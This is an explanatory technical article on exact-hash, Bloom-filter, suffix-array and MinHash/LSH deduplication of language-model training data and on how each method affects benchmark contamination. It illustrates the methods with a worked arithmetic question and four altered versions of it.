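# Exact-match and near-duplicate deduplication of language-model training data, and their effect on benchmark leakage

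## Kinds of duplicate and how they reach a benchmark score

Deduplication removes repeated text from a language model's training data. Some of that text consists of test questions, so duplication is a problem for measurement as well as training. Benchmark leakage, also called contamination, is the presence of test questions, or duplicates of them, in the training data. A model may answer a leaked question correctly and still fail on new questions of the same kind, so its score overstates what it can do.

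A training corpus is the collection of web pages, books, code and other documents that a model learns from. Software splits each document into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model to better predict each token from the ones before it. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, processed about 15 trillion tokens in its main training run. That is too much text to check by eye, so most checks use software that compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. For example, "A baker makes 48" contains two overlapping 3-grams of words, "A baker makes" and "baker makes 48".

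A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. GSM8K, a widely used example, tests grade-school arithmetic with 1,319 short word problems.

To avoid inflated scores, machine learning developers divide their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, on which they compare versions of the model, and a test set, which they hold back for the final measurement. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, explains that duplicates defeat this protection, because a model that has only memorised a file appears to generalise when the same file is in both the training and the test set. The separation is looser for language models, because benchmark authors publish their questions on the web, developers crawl the web for training data, and nobody separates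 the two in advance.

Many benchmarks include a training portion, and developers differ on whether to keep it out of a model's training data. *K2-Horizon* counts only matches with the test portion of GSM8K. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI removed matches with every portion of its benchmarks, because it also evaluated the model on some of the training questions.

### Item T and four versions of it

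Suppose that a benchmark contains the following question, item T, whose answer is 12:

> A baker makes 48 rolls each morning. She sells 30 at the market and gives 6 to her neighbours. How many rolls does she have left?

A corpus might contain any of these four texts. The last column shows how many of T's 24 three-word sequences (3-grams) appear in each one, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Version | Text | Answer | 3-grams shared with T |
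|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identical to T | 12 | 24 |
| B | T with "neighbors" for "neighbours" | 12 | 21 |
| C | "Each day 48 bread rolls come out of a baker's oven. Thirty go to market customers and six to people next door. How many remain?" | 12 | 0 |
| D | T with 52, 31 and 8 in place of 48, 30 and 6 | 13 | 15 |

Version A is an exact duplicate because it matches T character for character after whatever clean-up the researcher has stated. In *What Should We Remove?*, an audit of sixteen collections of maths problems, Xin (2026) standardised capitals, spacing and mathematical notation before comparing texts. If the clean-up also converted British spelling to American, version B would be an exact duplicate too.

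Without that rule, B is a near-duplicate, a text that shares most of its wording with another but is not identical to it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives real pairs from widely used corpora. One pair is a sentence about Cleveland with and without a comma. Another is two versions of an airline advert with different airports, countries and months, and with six flights a week in one and seven in the other.

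Version C is a semantic duplicate, equivalent to T in content but with little wording in common. Paraphrases and translations both count. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a naturally occurring example for a programming question that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The function in the training data does the same job as the benchmark's own solution, but the code looks quite different because it calls itself on each sublist, whereas the benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists still to process. Spiesberger and colleagues also count as a semantic duplicate a training problem that is more general than the test item, if learning to solve it is enough to solve the item.

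Version D is a changed instance, a question on the same template with different numbers or details and therefore a different answer. Reviewers in Xin's audit labeled such pairs separately, and researchers disagree about whether training on them counts as leakage. By wording alone, D is also a near-duplicate of T, and it looks far more like T than C does, although C has T's answer and D does not. A method that measures only shared wording will rank D above C as a match for T, which is the wrong order if the goal is to find copies of the problem.

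### How each version could help a model answer T

If a document with version A gives "12" after the question, the model can learn that continuation and recall it without doing the subtraction. A copy of the question alone helps less, so the scoring rule in *K2-Horizon* gives it a lower contamination score than a copy of the whole item. Version B works in nearly the same way as A, since 25 of its 26 words match.

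Magar and Schwartz found, however, that a model can memorise leaked items without the memory changing its answers. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leakage from a model's internal activity, draws on their work.

Version C can supply the number 12 only if the model connects the people next door with T's neighbours and matches the story's other details in the same way. It might instead help the model recall the method, which is to subtract both amounts from the total. Evidence is mixed on whether what a model learns from a paraphrase carries over to other wordings. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, into a training corpus, and the resulting models failed on the original questions. Yet models from the same experiment could retrieve personal details that had appeared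 in their training data only in paraphrased biographies, and on some queries the larger one did better than a model trained on exact copies. The MMLU failure is therefore weak evidence that paraphrases are harmless, especially as the models were small, with 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Recalling the answer from version D would produce the wrong answer, 13, but D can still teach the method. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report by the chip maker NVIDIA on its own language models, calls this "method leakage", a term that covers training problems that differ from a benchmark question only in surface details or numbers. Misplaced recall has also lowered performance in practice. WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank to fill, contains pairs that are almost identical but have opposite answers. Wei and colleagues found that models trained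 on one sentence of a pair did worse on its twin than on sentences they had never seen.

D also makes a model familiar with the template. The model learns that a short story with three quantities, ending in "how many are left", calls for subtraction and a single whole number. It can learn this from other questions in the same benchmark, without seeing any version of T. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models further on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. On some benchmarks, accuracy rose on the other half too, while scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. They call this pattern shallow generalization. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues found that inserting some of a benchmark's items did not help on the rest, apart from small gains on two benchmarks. The inserted items were a tiny fraction of a general corpus, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues used concentrated further training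 with worked reasoning attached to each item, which gives a model much more of the method to learn.

The four versions do not cover every case. A longer training problem might ask what the baker earns by selling her leftover rolls at 2 euros each, and its solution would include 12 as an intermediate result. NVIDIA's developers call this "answer leakage", and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports real instances for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

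### Three separate clean-up tasks

Deduplication removes repeats within the training corpus, which Allamanis calls "in-train" duplicates. Decontamination removes training texts that match benchmark items ("cross-set" duplicates). Benchmark authors may also have to remove repeats within the test set ("in-test" duplicates), because if a test contains both T and version B, one piece of arithmetic counts twice towards the score, whatever the model trained on.

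A single sentence can be all of these kinds of duplicate at once. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in the training portion of C4, a cleaned web crawl, and 61 times in its validation portion. Removing all but one of the training copies would still leave a match with the validation data.

Deduplication cannot be relied on to stop benchmark leakage, because it compares training texts with one another and not with the benchmark. Suppose that benchmark item T occurs in a corpus exactly once, on a teacher's web page. Even perfect deduplication finds no duplicate of that page and correctly keeps it. If a hundred sites carry T, perfect deduplication still leaves one copy.

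A single copy of a benchmark item in the training data can raise a model's score. Wei and colleagues started from an already deduplicated web corpus and removed the documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. They then inserted each benchmark item a randomly assigned number of times, from 0 to 256. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one insertion raised accuracy on PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA (everyday physical know-how).

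Deduplication and searches for benchmark contamination find different documents in the same corpus. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a corpus of 159.6 million model-written science documents, reports 1,729 near-duplicates from deduplication and 17 contaminated documents from a separate search against benchmarks. Xin removed repeats within each maths collection before auditing for contamination, but a policy that combined text matching with a language model's judgments still flagged 1,314 of the remaining 1.67 million items as matches to benchmark questions. Those fractions are small, but the benchmarks are small too. The six that Xin checked contain 1,949 questions in total.

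Decontamination has the opposite gap. It leaves a blurb with 60,000 copies in place as long as no benchmark contains it.

### How duplicates arise

The simplest source of duplicates is mirrors, meaning any sites that carry the same page. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in news corpora were articles that several sites had published with slightly different formatting. For example, one copy opened with the name of a town and another with the initials of a news agency. Programmers also copy code files from one project into another, and Allamanis found that many near-duplicates in a JavaScript collection were different versions of the same file.

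Benchmark items enter training data more directly through quotation, as when a blog post reproduces a question to explain it or a forum thread works through its solution. They also arrive in bulk when a public dataset includes a benchmark's test set. The counts in *K2-Horizon* may reflect this difference. Its developers removed 5,218 matches with GSM8K from 966 documents, more than five per document, which looks more like lists of questions than isolated quotations. For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they removed 1,619 matches from 1,462 documents, about one per document.

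Reusing datasets can leak a large part of a benchmark at once. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the later training datasets for Olmo 3, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. Questions in one benchmark can also come from another. The evaluation in *Concise-9B* (2026), a reasoning model, excluded 465 problems that overlapped with the model's training problems. Most were either MATH test problems that nearly duplicate training problems or questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, that derive from MMLU test questions.

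Templates produce near-duplicates and changed instances without anyone copying a finished text. The airline adverts came from a program that filled in airports and dates, and Lee and colleagues judged that programs like this generated much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wikipedia. Mathematics is especially prone to this. According to Xin, many collections of competition problems reuse a few templates with new numbers, renamed variables or reordered conditions. Version D could easily arise this way without anyone having seen T.

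Translating a benchmark item removes nearly all the wording it shares with the original. NVIDIA's developers found MATH-500 problems in Chinese in their training data, some of them altered to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They also found a well-known travel puzzle in other languages, with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50 in one case. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token corpus of text translated across 36 languages, and a benchmark item left in the source text of such a corpus could end up in all of them. The search in *K2-Horizon* looks for shared runs of tokens, so it will not find a translated or paraphrased item, as its developers acknowledge.

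Synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases existing documents or turns them into questions and answers, has become a major source of training text. About three quarters of the tokens that *K2-Horizon* took from one large family of public web datasets are rephrasings, translations or generated question-answer pairs. If a source document contains a benchmark item, the rewriting model may produce text very like version C. The model may also introduce an item that the source didn't contain. In *QVAC Genesis III*, all 17 contaminated documents came from a part of the corpus where the generating model had repeated GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) identifies distillation, the training of one model on another's output, as another way benchmark content can get past exact deduplication.

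## Exact matching by hash, shared substring and token count

Exact matching looks for identical texts or identical stretches of text. *Olmo 3* still had 38.7 billion web documents when deduplication began, so comparing every document with every other would have taken about 7.5 × 10²⁰ comparisons. Most methods avoid this by computing a hash, which is a fixed-length number, from each text. Identical texts always have identical hashes, so the program only has to look for repeated numbers.

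### Hashing whole documents

The pipeline for Chinese web pages in *CORTEX* (2026) follows a typical procedure:

1. Normalise the text. The program converts variant forms of a character to a standard one (a Unicode rule called NFKC), evens out spaces and line breaks, deletes invisible characters and trims both ends.
2. Hash the result to a 128-bit number.
3. Look up the hash. The program divides the hash by the number of storage buckets and uses the remainder to pick a bucket. Identical texts always land in the same bucket, so it can search the buckets one at a time and still find every repeat in the corpus.
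4. Drop the repeats. The program keeps the earliest document with each hash and copies only those documents into the new corpus.

Step 4 would remove version A of item T but keep version B, which differs from T by a single letter. A hash function mixes every character of the input into every part of the output, so changing one character flips about half of the output's bits. Designers choose this behavior to spread similar texts evenly over the buckets and make accidental matches rare. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Comparing hashes therefore can't reveal that two texts are nearly the same.

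Two different texts can share a hash by accident. If the hashes behave like random numbers, the expected number of these collisions among 38.7 billion documents is about 40 with 64-bit hashes and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 128-bit hashes. A program can remove the remaining risk by comparing the texts themselves whenever two hashes match. *Merlin* (Schelpe, 2026) describes a commercial tool that does this.

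### Which edits normalisation repairs

Normalisation undoes only the edits its rules cover. The rules in *CORTEX* fix extra spaces, different line endings, invisible characters left over from web pages, and the wide digits common in Chinese and Japanese text. They don't change the spelling "neighbors", an added comma or a changed capital. Lower-casing would fix the capital, and removing punctuation would remove the comma. NFKC doesn't convert a curly apostrophe to a straight one, so two copies of version C could fail to match because of the apostrophe in "baker's".

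An exact-match filter can miss many benchmark copies because of one unanticipated edit. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained search models to find restatements of maths problems, and used exact text matching against lists of benchmark questions to keep those questions out of the training data. Some copies in the source corpus carried a stray header from optical character recognition software, so the filter missed them, and about 33% of the training rows were built on a benchmark question. Both training sets in the main comparison had this leak, and it accounted for only about 1 point of the 45-point gap between them.

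Each additional normalization rule can merge texts that differ in meaningful ways. NFKC turns 5² into 52, which matters in a maths corpus. Ignoring spaces at the start of a line would merge two Python programs that differ only in indentation, even though indentation can change what a program does.

### Paragraphs, lines and opening characters

Suppose that two blogs quote question T in full but discuss it differently. The full pages differ, so document hashing keeps both. Hashing each paragraph separately finds the repeated question if it has its own paragraph. According to Lee and colleagues, C4 was deduplicated this way, by removing paragraphs whose hash had already occurred.

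Developers often deduplicate at several levels. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, removed repeated web addresses first, then repeated documents, then repeated paragraphs. Checking addresses takes the least computation, and the first two steps leave far fewer documents for later processing. Paragraphs came last because removing them from a page can disrupt later analysis of its content. The pipeline in *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, also works on single lines. If a line occurs more than a set number of times (5 by default), the pipeline keeps only the first few occurrences, which removes repeated navigation menus and disclaimers.

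Paragraph removal can separate a benchmark question from its answer. In the example of the two blogs, the second page loses the question but keeps its own discussion, including the answer 12. The remaining text is probably less useful to a model than the full item, but a later search for T's wording won't find it.

RealNews, a corpus of news articles, was deduplicated by hashing only the first 100 characters of each document and dropping any document whose hash had already occurred. This method finds a reprint with a different ending but misses one with a different opening, which is a serious weakness for news because sites often change the first few words. It can also drop text that is not a duplicate. T's first 100 characters run as far as the "m" of "How many". A question with the same story that ends "How many rolls does she part with?" has the same first 100 characters but the answer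 36, so the rule would drop it.

### Bloom filters

A list of hashes takes a lot of memory. For the 12.7 billion documents that remained in *Olmo 3* after exact deduplication, 128-bit hashes alone would fill about 200 gigabytes. A Bloom filter can check for duplicates approximately in much less space, and RealNews, *Dolma* and *PLLuM* all used one.

In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) explain how a Bloom filter works. The filter is a row of bits, all initially 0. To record a text, the program applies several hash functions to it, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new text, the program computes its positions in the same way. If any of the bits there is still 0, the text is certainly new. If all of them are 1, the program treats the text as a duplicate.

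That last step can discard a document that isn't a duplicate. With a row of ten bits and two hash functions, the first document might set bits 2 and 7, and the second bits 4 and 9. If a third document, entirely different from both, is assigned bits 2 and 9, the program discards it because both bits are already 1. The program never keeps an exact duplicate, because no bit ever goes back to 0.

For n recorded texts, m bits and k hash functions, the chance that a new text looks like a duplicate is about

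(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With the best choice of k, a false-positive rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per text, and each further tenfold reduction in that rate requires another 4.8 bits. At 1%, the 12.7 billion documents would need about 15 gigabytes instead of 200, but deduplication would wrongly discard up to 1% of the unique documents.

Whether a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what the filter stores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) makes a good argument for accepting it when the filter stores n-grams instead of whole documents. The program removes a paragraph only if more than a set fraction of its n-grams are already in the filter. If that fraction is 80%, a new paragraph with 100 n-grams will be kept, because only about one of them will match by accident. If the filter stores one hash per document, however, every false positive removes a document. A rate of 10⁻¹² would have needed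 6.5 terabytes of memory. Since the filter's size is proportional to the negative logarithm of the rate, 1% needs about a sixth of that.

*FLUX*, another web-text pipeline (2026), tested six false-positive rates from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹. Raising the rate over much of this range did not change what the filter kept, but near the top the filter began to remove unique text. *FLUX* adds that the filter must be sized for roughly the right number of n-grams. Otherwise the rate rises sharply. By the formula above, a filter built for a 1% rate but given twice the planned number of entries has a rate of about 16%.

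### Suffix arrays

Paragraph hashing works only if the repeated passage is exactly a paragraph. A suffix array finds repeated passages wherever they start and end. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents of a corpus into one long sequence and sorted its suffixes, a suffix being everything from some position to the end of the sequence. The suffix array is the list of starting positions in sorted order. They illustrate it with the word "banana":

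| Starting position | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | – |
| 4 | ana | 1 |
| 2 | anana | 3 |
| 1 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 0 |
| 3 | nana | 2 |

Sorting puts repeats next to each other because any entry that falls between two entries beginning with "ana" must also begin with "ana". The program therefore only has to compare each entry with the one above it. With a minimum length of three letters, it reports that "ana" occurs at positions 2 and 4. In a real corpus, the two positions may be in documents billions of words apart and will still be next to each other in the sorted list. Building the array takes time proportional to the length of the corpus, and storing it takes 8 bytes per token.

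Lee and colleagues set the minimum at 50 tokens. When two documents shared a run at least that long, the team cut it from one and kept the rest of that document. They reasoned that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one is copying the other or both are quoting a third source. The method also catches many near-duplicates, since a lightly edited page usually still has long unedited stretches. In C4, 77% of the documents that their near-duplicate search removed also contained a 50-token run that the suffix array had found. The method can also find repeats that document-level methods miss. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), it removed about another 7% of the tokens in a web corpus that had already been through near-duplicate removal.

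The 50-token minimum is a serious limitation for benchmark questions, because a shorter text can't match even an exact copy of itself. T has about 30 tokens, so the suffix array could find it only as part of a longer copied passage, for example if two sites reproduced the same worked solution along with the question, or the same list of benchmark questions in the same order. One of the corpora that Lee and colleagues studied, the One Billion Word benchmark, consists of single sentences, and 90% of them fall below the minimum. The suffix array removed about an eighth as much from it as the near-duplicate search did.

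A lower minimum would help with short questions. In one experiment, Gowtham and colleagues flagged any document that shared 13 consecutive tokens with another. If that rule counted words instead of tokens, it would flag version B, which shares 18 consecutive words with T, but not version D, whose changed numbers leave no shared run longer than 10 words. But many stock phrases are longer than 13 tokens, so two unrelated books with the same copyright notice would count as duplicates.

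### Token counts

Token counts offer two even simpler rules, both rough heuristics. The first treats texts of equal length as duplicates. Identical texts must have the same length, so a program looking for exact copies can compare lengths first and skip any pair that differs, but equal length is weak evidence of duplication. Counting words as tokens, T, B and D have 26 each and C has 25, so the rule catches B, wrongly merges D with T, and misses C.

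Matching by length would also merge many unrelated questions. If the lengths of GSM8K's 1,319 questions were spread evenly over 100 different values, about 8,000 pairs would have the same length by chance. Allowing a difference of one word, to catch C, would roughly triple that number.

The second rule counts the tokens that two texts share, in any order. We can compare the four versions with another question, whose answer is 28: "A farmer picks 48 apples each day and takes the best 20 to market. How many stay at the farm?"

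| Text | Words | Longest run of words shared with T | Words shared with T in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| B | 26 | 18 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 2 | 9 |
| D | 26 | 10 | 23 |
| Farmer question | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The farmer question shares more words with T than C does, mostly words like "a", "to" and "how" that appear in any problem of this kind. Any cut-off low enough to include C would also include the farmer question. But unlike a hash, the rule still finds a problem after someone has rearranged its conditions.

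### Cost, reliability and coverage

Developers usually run document hashing first because it takes little compute. *Olmo 3* used it even though the near-duplicate search that followed would also have found identical documents. Hashing removed about two thirds of the documents before the more compute-intensive search began.

Exact matching is also easy to audit. It has no similarity threshold, so any two correct programs that prepare the text in the same way must give the same result. When programs do disagree, the reason is usually easier to find than with approximate methods. Schelpe ran the commercial tool on 22.2 million passages and got the same number of unique passages as with a standard Python function. In a separate test on 640 prompts, the tool and a reference program disagreed on five. Schelpe traced all five to an invisible line-ending character that one program kept and the other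 removed.

Exact matching produces almost no false positives, except those introduced by a Bloom filter or an overly broad normalisation rule. But two texts can be identical without leakage. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) compared its code-search benchmark with its training data after applying NFKC normalisation, lower-casing and standardising spaces. In one part of the benchmark, 46 questions had an exact match, all of them generic titles of 12 words or fewer, such as "Copy an array". A language model had written the training questions and people on forums had written the benchmark questions, so coincidence is a more likely explanation than leakage. No match included both a question and its code.

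The main weakness of exact matching is that it misses duplicates whose text differs, and how many it misses depends on where the duplicates come from. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) searched a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918 with MinHash, which estimates how many word sequences two texts share, and found 411 clusters of duplicates. It found 322 groups of exact duplicates, many of them repeated uploads of the same scan. Neither method could match a clean transcription of a book with a scan of another edition in period spelling.

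The results were very different for chat prompts. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared byte-exact matching with MinHash on 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Schelpe reports the results as percentages "of duplicates", 5.81% for byte-exact matching and 31.32% for MinHash, but doesn't define the total. They are most likely the shares of prompts that each method flagged, about 770 and 4,130 prompts.

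These counts are of flagged texts, not verified duplicates, so they don't establish that exact matching missed four fifths of the real duplicates. Some of the extra matches may be false. For instance, MinHash compared runs of three words, and prompts of one or two words have none, so a program that doesn't handle such prompts separately may treat them all as matches for each other. The exact method used no normalisation, and lower-casing the text and trimming spaces might have narrowed the gap.

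## Near-duplicate detection with MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Exact matching misses near-duplicates such as version B. The standard way to find them combines MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share, with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which picks out the pairs worth comparing. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) lists the developers of GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among those who have used MinHash.

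### Jaccard similarity

The program first turns each text into the set of its n-grams, usually runs of five words. Once T is lower-cased and its punctuation removed, it has 22 5-grams. A set contains each n-gram only once, so a sentence that occurs ten times on a page counts once.

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two together:

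J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Changing "neighbours" to "neighbors" alters the five 5-grams that contain the word. T and B therefore share 17 5-grams, and each has 5 that the other lacks, so J = 17/27 = 0.63. The three new numbers in D alter 14 5-grams, which leaves 8 shared out of 36 distinct 5-grams, so J = 0.22. T and C share no 5-grams, so J = 0.

A single edit matters much more in a short text than in a long one. If a text has L words and someone changes one word near the middle, its similarity to the original is

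J = (L − 2n + 1) / (L + 1),

assuming that no n-gram repeats. For a page of 1,000 words and 5-grams, J = 991/1,001 = 0.99. Many pipelines count two texts as duplicates only if J is at least 0.8, and a text needs at least 49 words to stay above that level after one such edit. T has 26.

J is also low whenever one text is much longer than the other. If a 1,000-word blog post quotes T in full, the two share 22 of 996 5-grams, so J is only 0.02, even though the containment of T in the post (the share of T's n-grams that appear there) is 100%. MinHash on whole documents can therefore find repeated pages but will rarely find a benchmark question inside a longer page.

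### The MinHash signature

A long page has thousands of n-grams, so comparing full sets is slow. MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers. For each of k different hash functions, the program hashes every n-gram in the text and keeps the smallest result. These k values form the text's signature.

The table shows four of the 27 distinct 5-grams in T and B, with invented hash values.

| 5-gram | In T | In B | First hash | Second hash |
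|---|---|---|---|---|
| rolls each morning she sells | yes | yes | 17 | 52 |
| at the market and gives | yes | yes | 64 | 38 |
| to her neighbours how many | yes | no | 41 | 9 |
| to her neighbors how many | no | yes | 88 | 73 |

If these were the only 5-grams, the texts' minimum hash values would match under the first hash function (17 for both) but differ under the second (9 for T and 38 for B).

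The chance of agreement equals the Jaccard similarity J, which is 17/27. A good hash function assigns values as if at random, so each of the 27 5-grams is equally likely to have the smallest value. If that 5-gram is one of the 17 that T and B share, it is the minimum for both texts and they agree. If it is one of the other 10, it is the minimum for only one text and they disagree.

The program estimates J as the share of the k positions where two signatures agree. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliWeb v1*, a report on a corpus of Somali web text, gives the standard error of this estimate as

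√(J(1 − J)/k).

For T and B with 112 hashes, the standard error is about 0.05, so an estimate from 0.53 to 0.73 would not be unusual. Halving the error requires four times as many hashes. With 32-bit hashes, a signature of 112 values takes up 448 bytes, regardless of the document's length.

### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but a million documents still form about 500 billion pairs. LSH avoids most of these comparisons by cutting each signature into b bands of r hashes. For each band, the program puts documents in the same bucket if all r hashes agree. It then compares only candidate pairs, which are pairs of documents that share a bucket for at least one band.

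Suppose that two documents have Jaccard similarity s. All r hashes in a given band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. The chance that all b bands fail is (1 − s^r)^b. The pair therefore becomes a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, used 14 bands of 8 hashes on a corpus of Armenian news. The formula gives these probabilities for their settings:

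| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.22 (T and D) | 0.00008 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.63 (T and B) | 0.30 |
| 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.9996 |

The probability rises most steeply near s = (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.72 here. Longer bands raise this similarity because more hashes must match at once, while adding bands lowers it because a pair gets more chances to match.

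With these settings, one spelling change prevents a match between B and T about seven times in ten. With the same change on a 1,000-word page, the chance that all 14 bands fail to match, and the copy is missed, is below one in a trillion.

### Checking the candidates

Many programs check each candidate pair before removing anything, because a shared band is only evidence of similarity. Dahir's program computes the true Jaccard similarity from the full n-gram sets and accepts the pair if the similarity is at least 0.80. Other programs compare the two signatures, which is faster but leaves sampling error in the result.

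Lee and colleagues first required a true Jaccard similarity above 0.8, then an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The edit distance is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

If we count words as tokens, T and B have an edit similarity of 1 − 1/26 = 0.96, and T and D have 1 − 3/26 = 0.88. Edit similarity alone would accept both pairs as duplicates, but the Jaccard test rejects both, even though B is a real copy. The edit-similarity test is useful mainly for long texts in which someone has moved passages around. Swapping the two halves of a 1,000-word page leaves its Jaccard similarity at about 0.99, but its edit similarity falls far below 0.8. Whether such a page should count as a duplicate depends on the purpose. It probably should when the goal is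 to remove repeated training text, but Lee and colleagues' rule would not remove it.

Computing an edit distance takes time proportional to the product of the two documents' lengths, so it is practical only for candidate pairs. Even with this check and very long signatures, Lee and colleagues' search of C4 used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the energy they estimate for training one of their larger models on the same corpus.

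Khan and colleagues skip the similarity check and treat every candidate pair as duplicates. The banding curve alone therefore determines the chance that a pair counts as duplicates, correctly or not. With 14 bands of 8, about one in twenty pairs at a similarity of 0.5 would count as duplicates. That could be a lot of pairs in a corpus full of pages with similar templates.

### Clusters and chains

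Duplicates often come in groups, so deduplication requires a rule for choosing which documents to keep. The usual method links every matching pair of documents, then finds the connected components, which are groups in which a chain of links joins any two documents. It keeps one document from each component. Dahir and *Wieszcz-XIX* both keep the longest.

Keeping only one text from each connected component can delete texts that are not alike. Suppose a news site revises a story nine times, and each revision replaces 10 of the story's 90 original 5-grams with new ones. Each version and the next share 80 of their 100 distinct 5-grams, so J = 0.8, and a threshold of 0.8 joins all ten versions into one component. The first and last versions share no 5-grams, but at most one of them is kept.

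Lee and colleagues found a component of 250,933 documents in C4, and 280 components with more than 5,000 documents each. Some of these may be chains, but a website that fills one template with thousands of product names would produce a large component without chaining. Most components in C4, about 1.8 million, were single pairs, which cannot be chains.

One remedy is community detection, which splits a component into groups that have many lines inside them and few between them. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) used it to stop a few false matches from merging unrelated groups of news articles. Another remedy is to process documents in order and compare each one only with those already kept. In the example of the revised story, the program would keep the first version, drop the second, and keep the third, because the third shares only 70 of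 110 5-grams with the first (J = 0.64).

### Settings in recent pipelines

Pipelines differ widely in their settings. The last two columns below show the results of the banding formula for a pair with J = 0.8 and for T and B.

| Source | Words per n-gram | Hashes | Bands × hashes per band | Jaccard threshold | Candidate chance at 0.8 | Candidate chance for T and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 5 | 9,000 | 450 × 20 | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.04 |
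| Arakelyan and colleagues | 5 | 112 | 14 × 8 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 5 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Dahir | 3 | 64 | 16 × 4 | 0.8 | 0.9998 | 0.999 |

Longer signatures allow a sharper cut-off. With 9,000 hashes, Lee and colleagues' program proposes nearly every pair with a similarity of 0.8 but only about 30% of pairs at 0.7. With 64 hashes, there is a trade-off between missing duplicates and proposing too many pairs. *Wieszcz-XIX* misses 23% of pairs that lie exactly at its threshold. Dahir's short bands miss almost none, but they also propose 64% of pairs at 0.5, which the program then has to compare and reject. The corpus was small enough for this to be practical, and removing near-duplicates from 1.08 million documents took about five minutes on a laptop.

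Shorter n-grams make the similarity less sensitive to edits, because each changed word affects fewer of them. With 3-grams, T and B share 21 of 27, and J rises to 0.78. Dahir's program would almost certainly select the pair as a candidate, then reject it because 0.78 is just below its threshold of 0.80. The pair might also become a candidate under the Armenian settings, but a check of the true similarity against 0.72 would reject it too. So if they check their candidates, all four pipelines would miss a one-letter change in a question of this length.

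Khan and colleagues tested a range of settings on scientific papers and got the best results from single words, 256 hashes and a threshold of 0.5. With these settings, B would count as a duplicate of T (J = 23/25 = 0.92), but so would D (J = 21/27 = 0.78). C would still be missed, at 0.23. Settings that suit long papers would therefore treat many different arithmetic problems as duplicates.

The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. Arakelyan and colleagues chose 0.72 because newspapers often shorten or edit the agency stories they reprint, and they argue that the usual 0.8 misses most of these reprints. A clean-up rule can matter even more than the threshold. Their program replaces digits with zeros before computing similarities, which is sensible for news, where copies may differ only in a date or a price. On maths problems, the same rule would make T and D identical and raise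 their similarity from 0.22 to 1.

### Agreement between implementations

Two correct MinHash programs can give different results because the minimum values depend on the hash functions, and each program uses its own. With 14 bands of 8 values, each program has a 30% chance of proposing T and B as a candidate pair. If the hash functions are independent, there is a 42% chance that one program will propose the pair and the other won't. The results will almost never differ for a long page and a copy with one changed word.

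Arakelyan and colleagues compared their program with datasketch, a widely used Python library, and NVIDIA's NeMo-Curator. They ran datasketch with the same settings on a 1% sample of the corpus. It found 449 duplicate documents, 430 of which their own program had already flagged. On the full corpus of 5.82 million documents, NeMo-Curator flagged 23.5% for removal, and their own program flagged 22.4%. On a sample of 100,000 documents, the two programs made the same decision for 99.2%.

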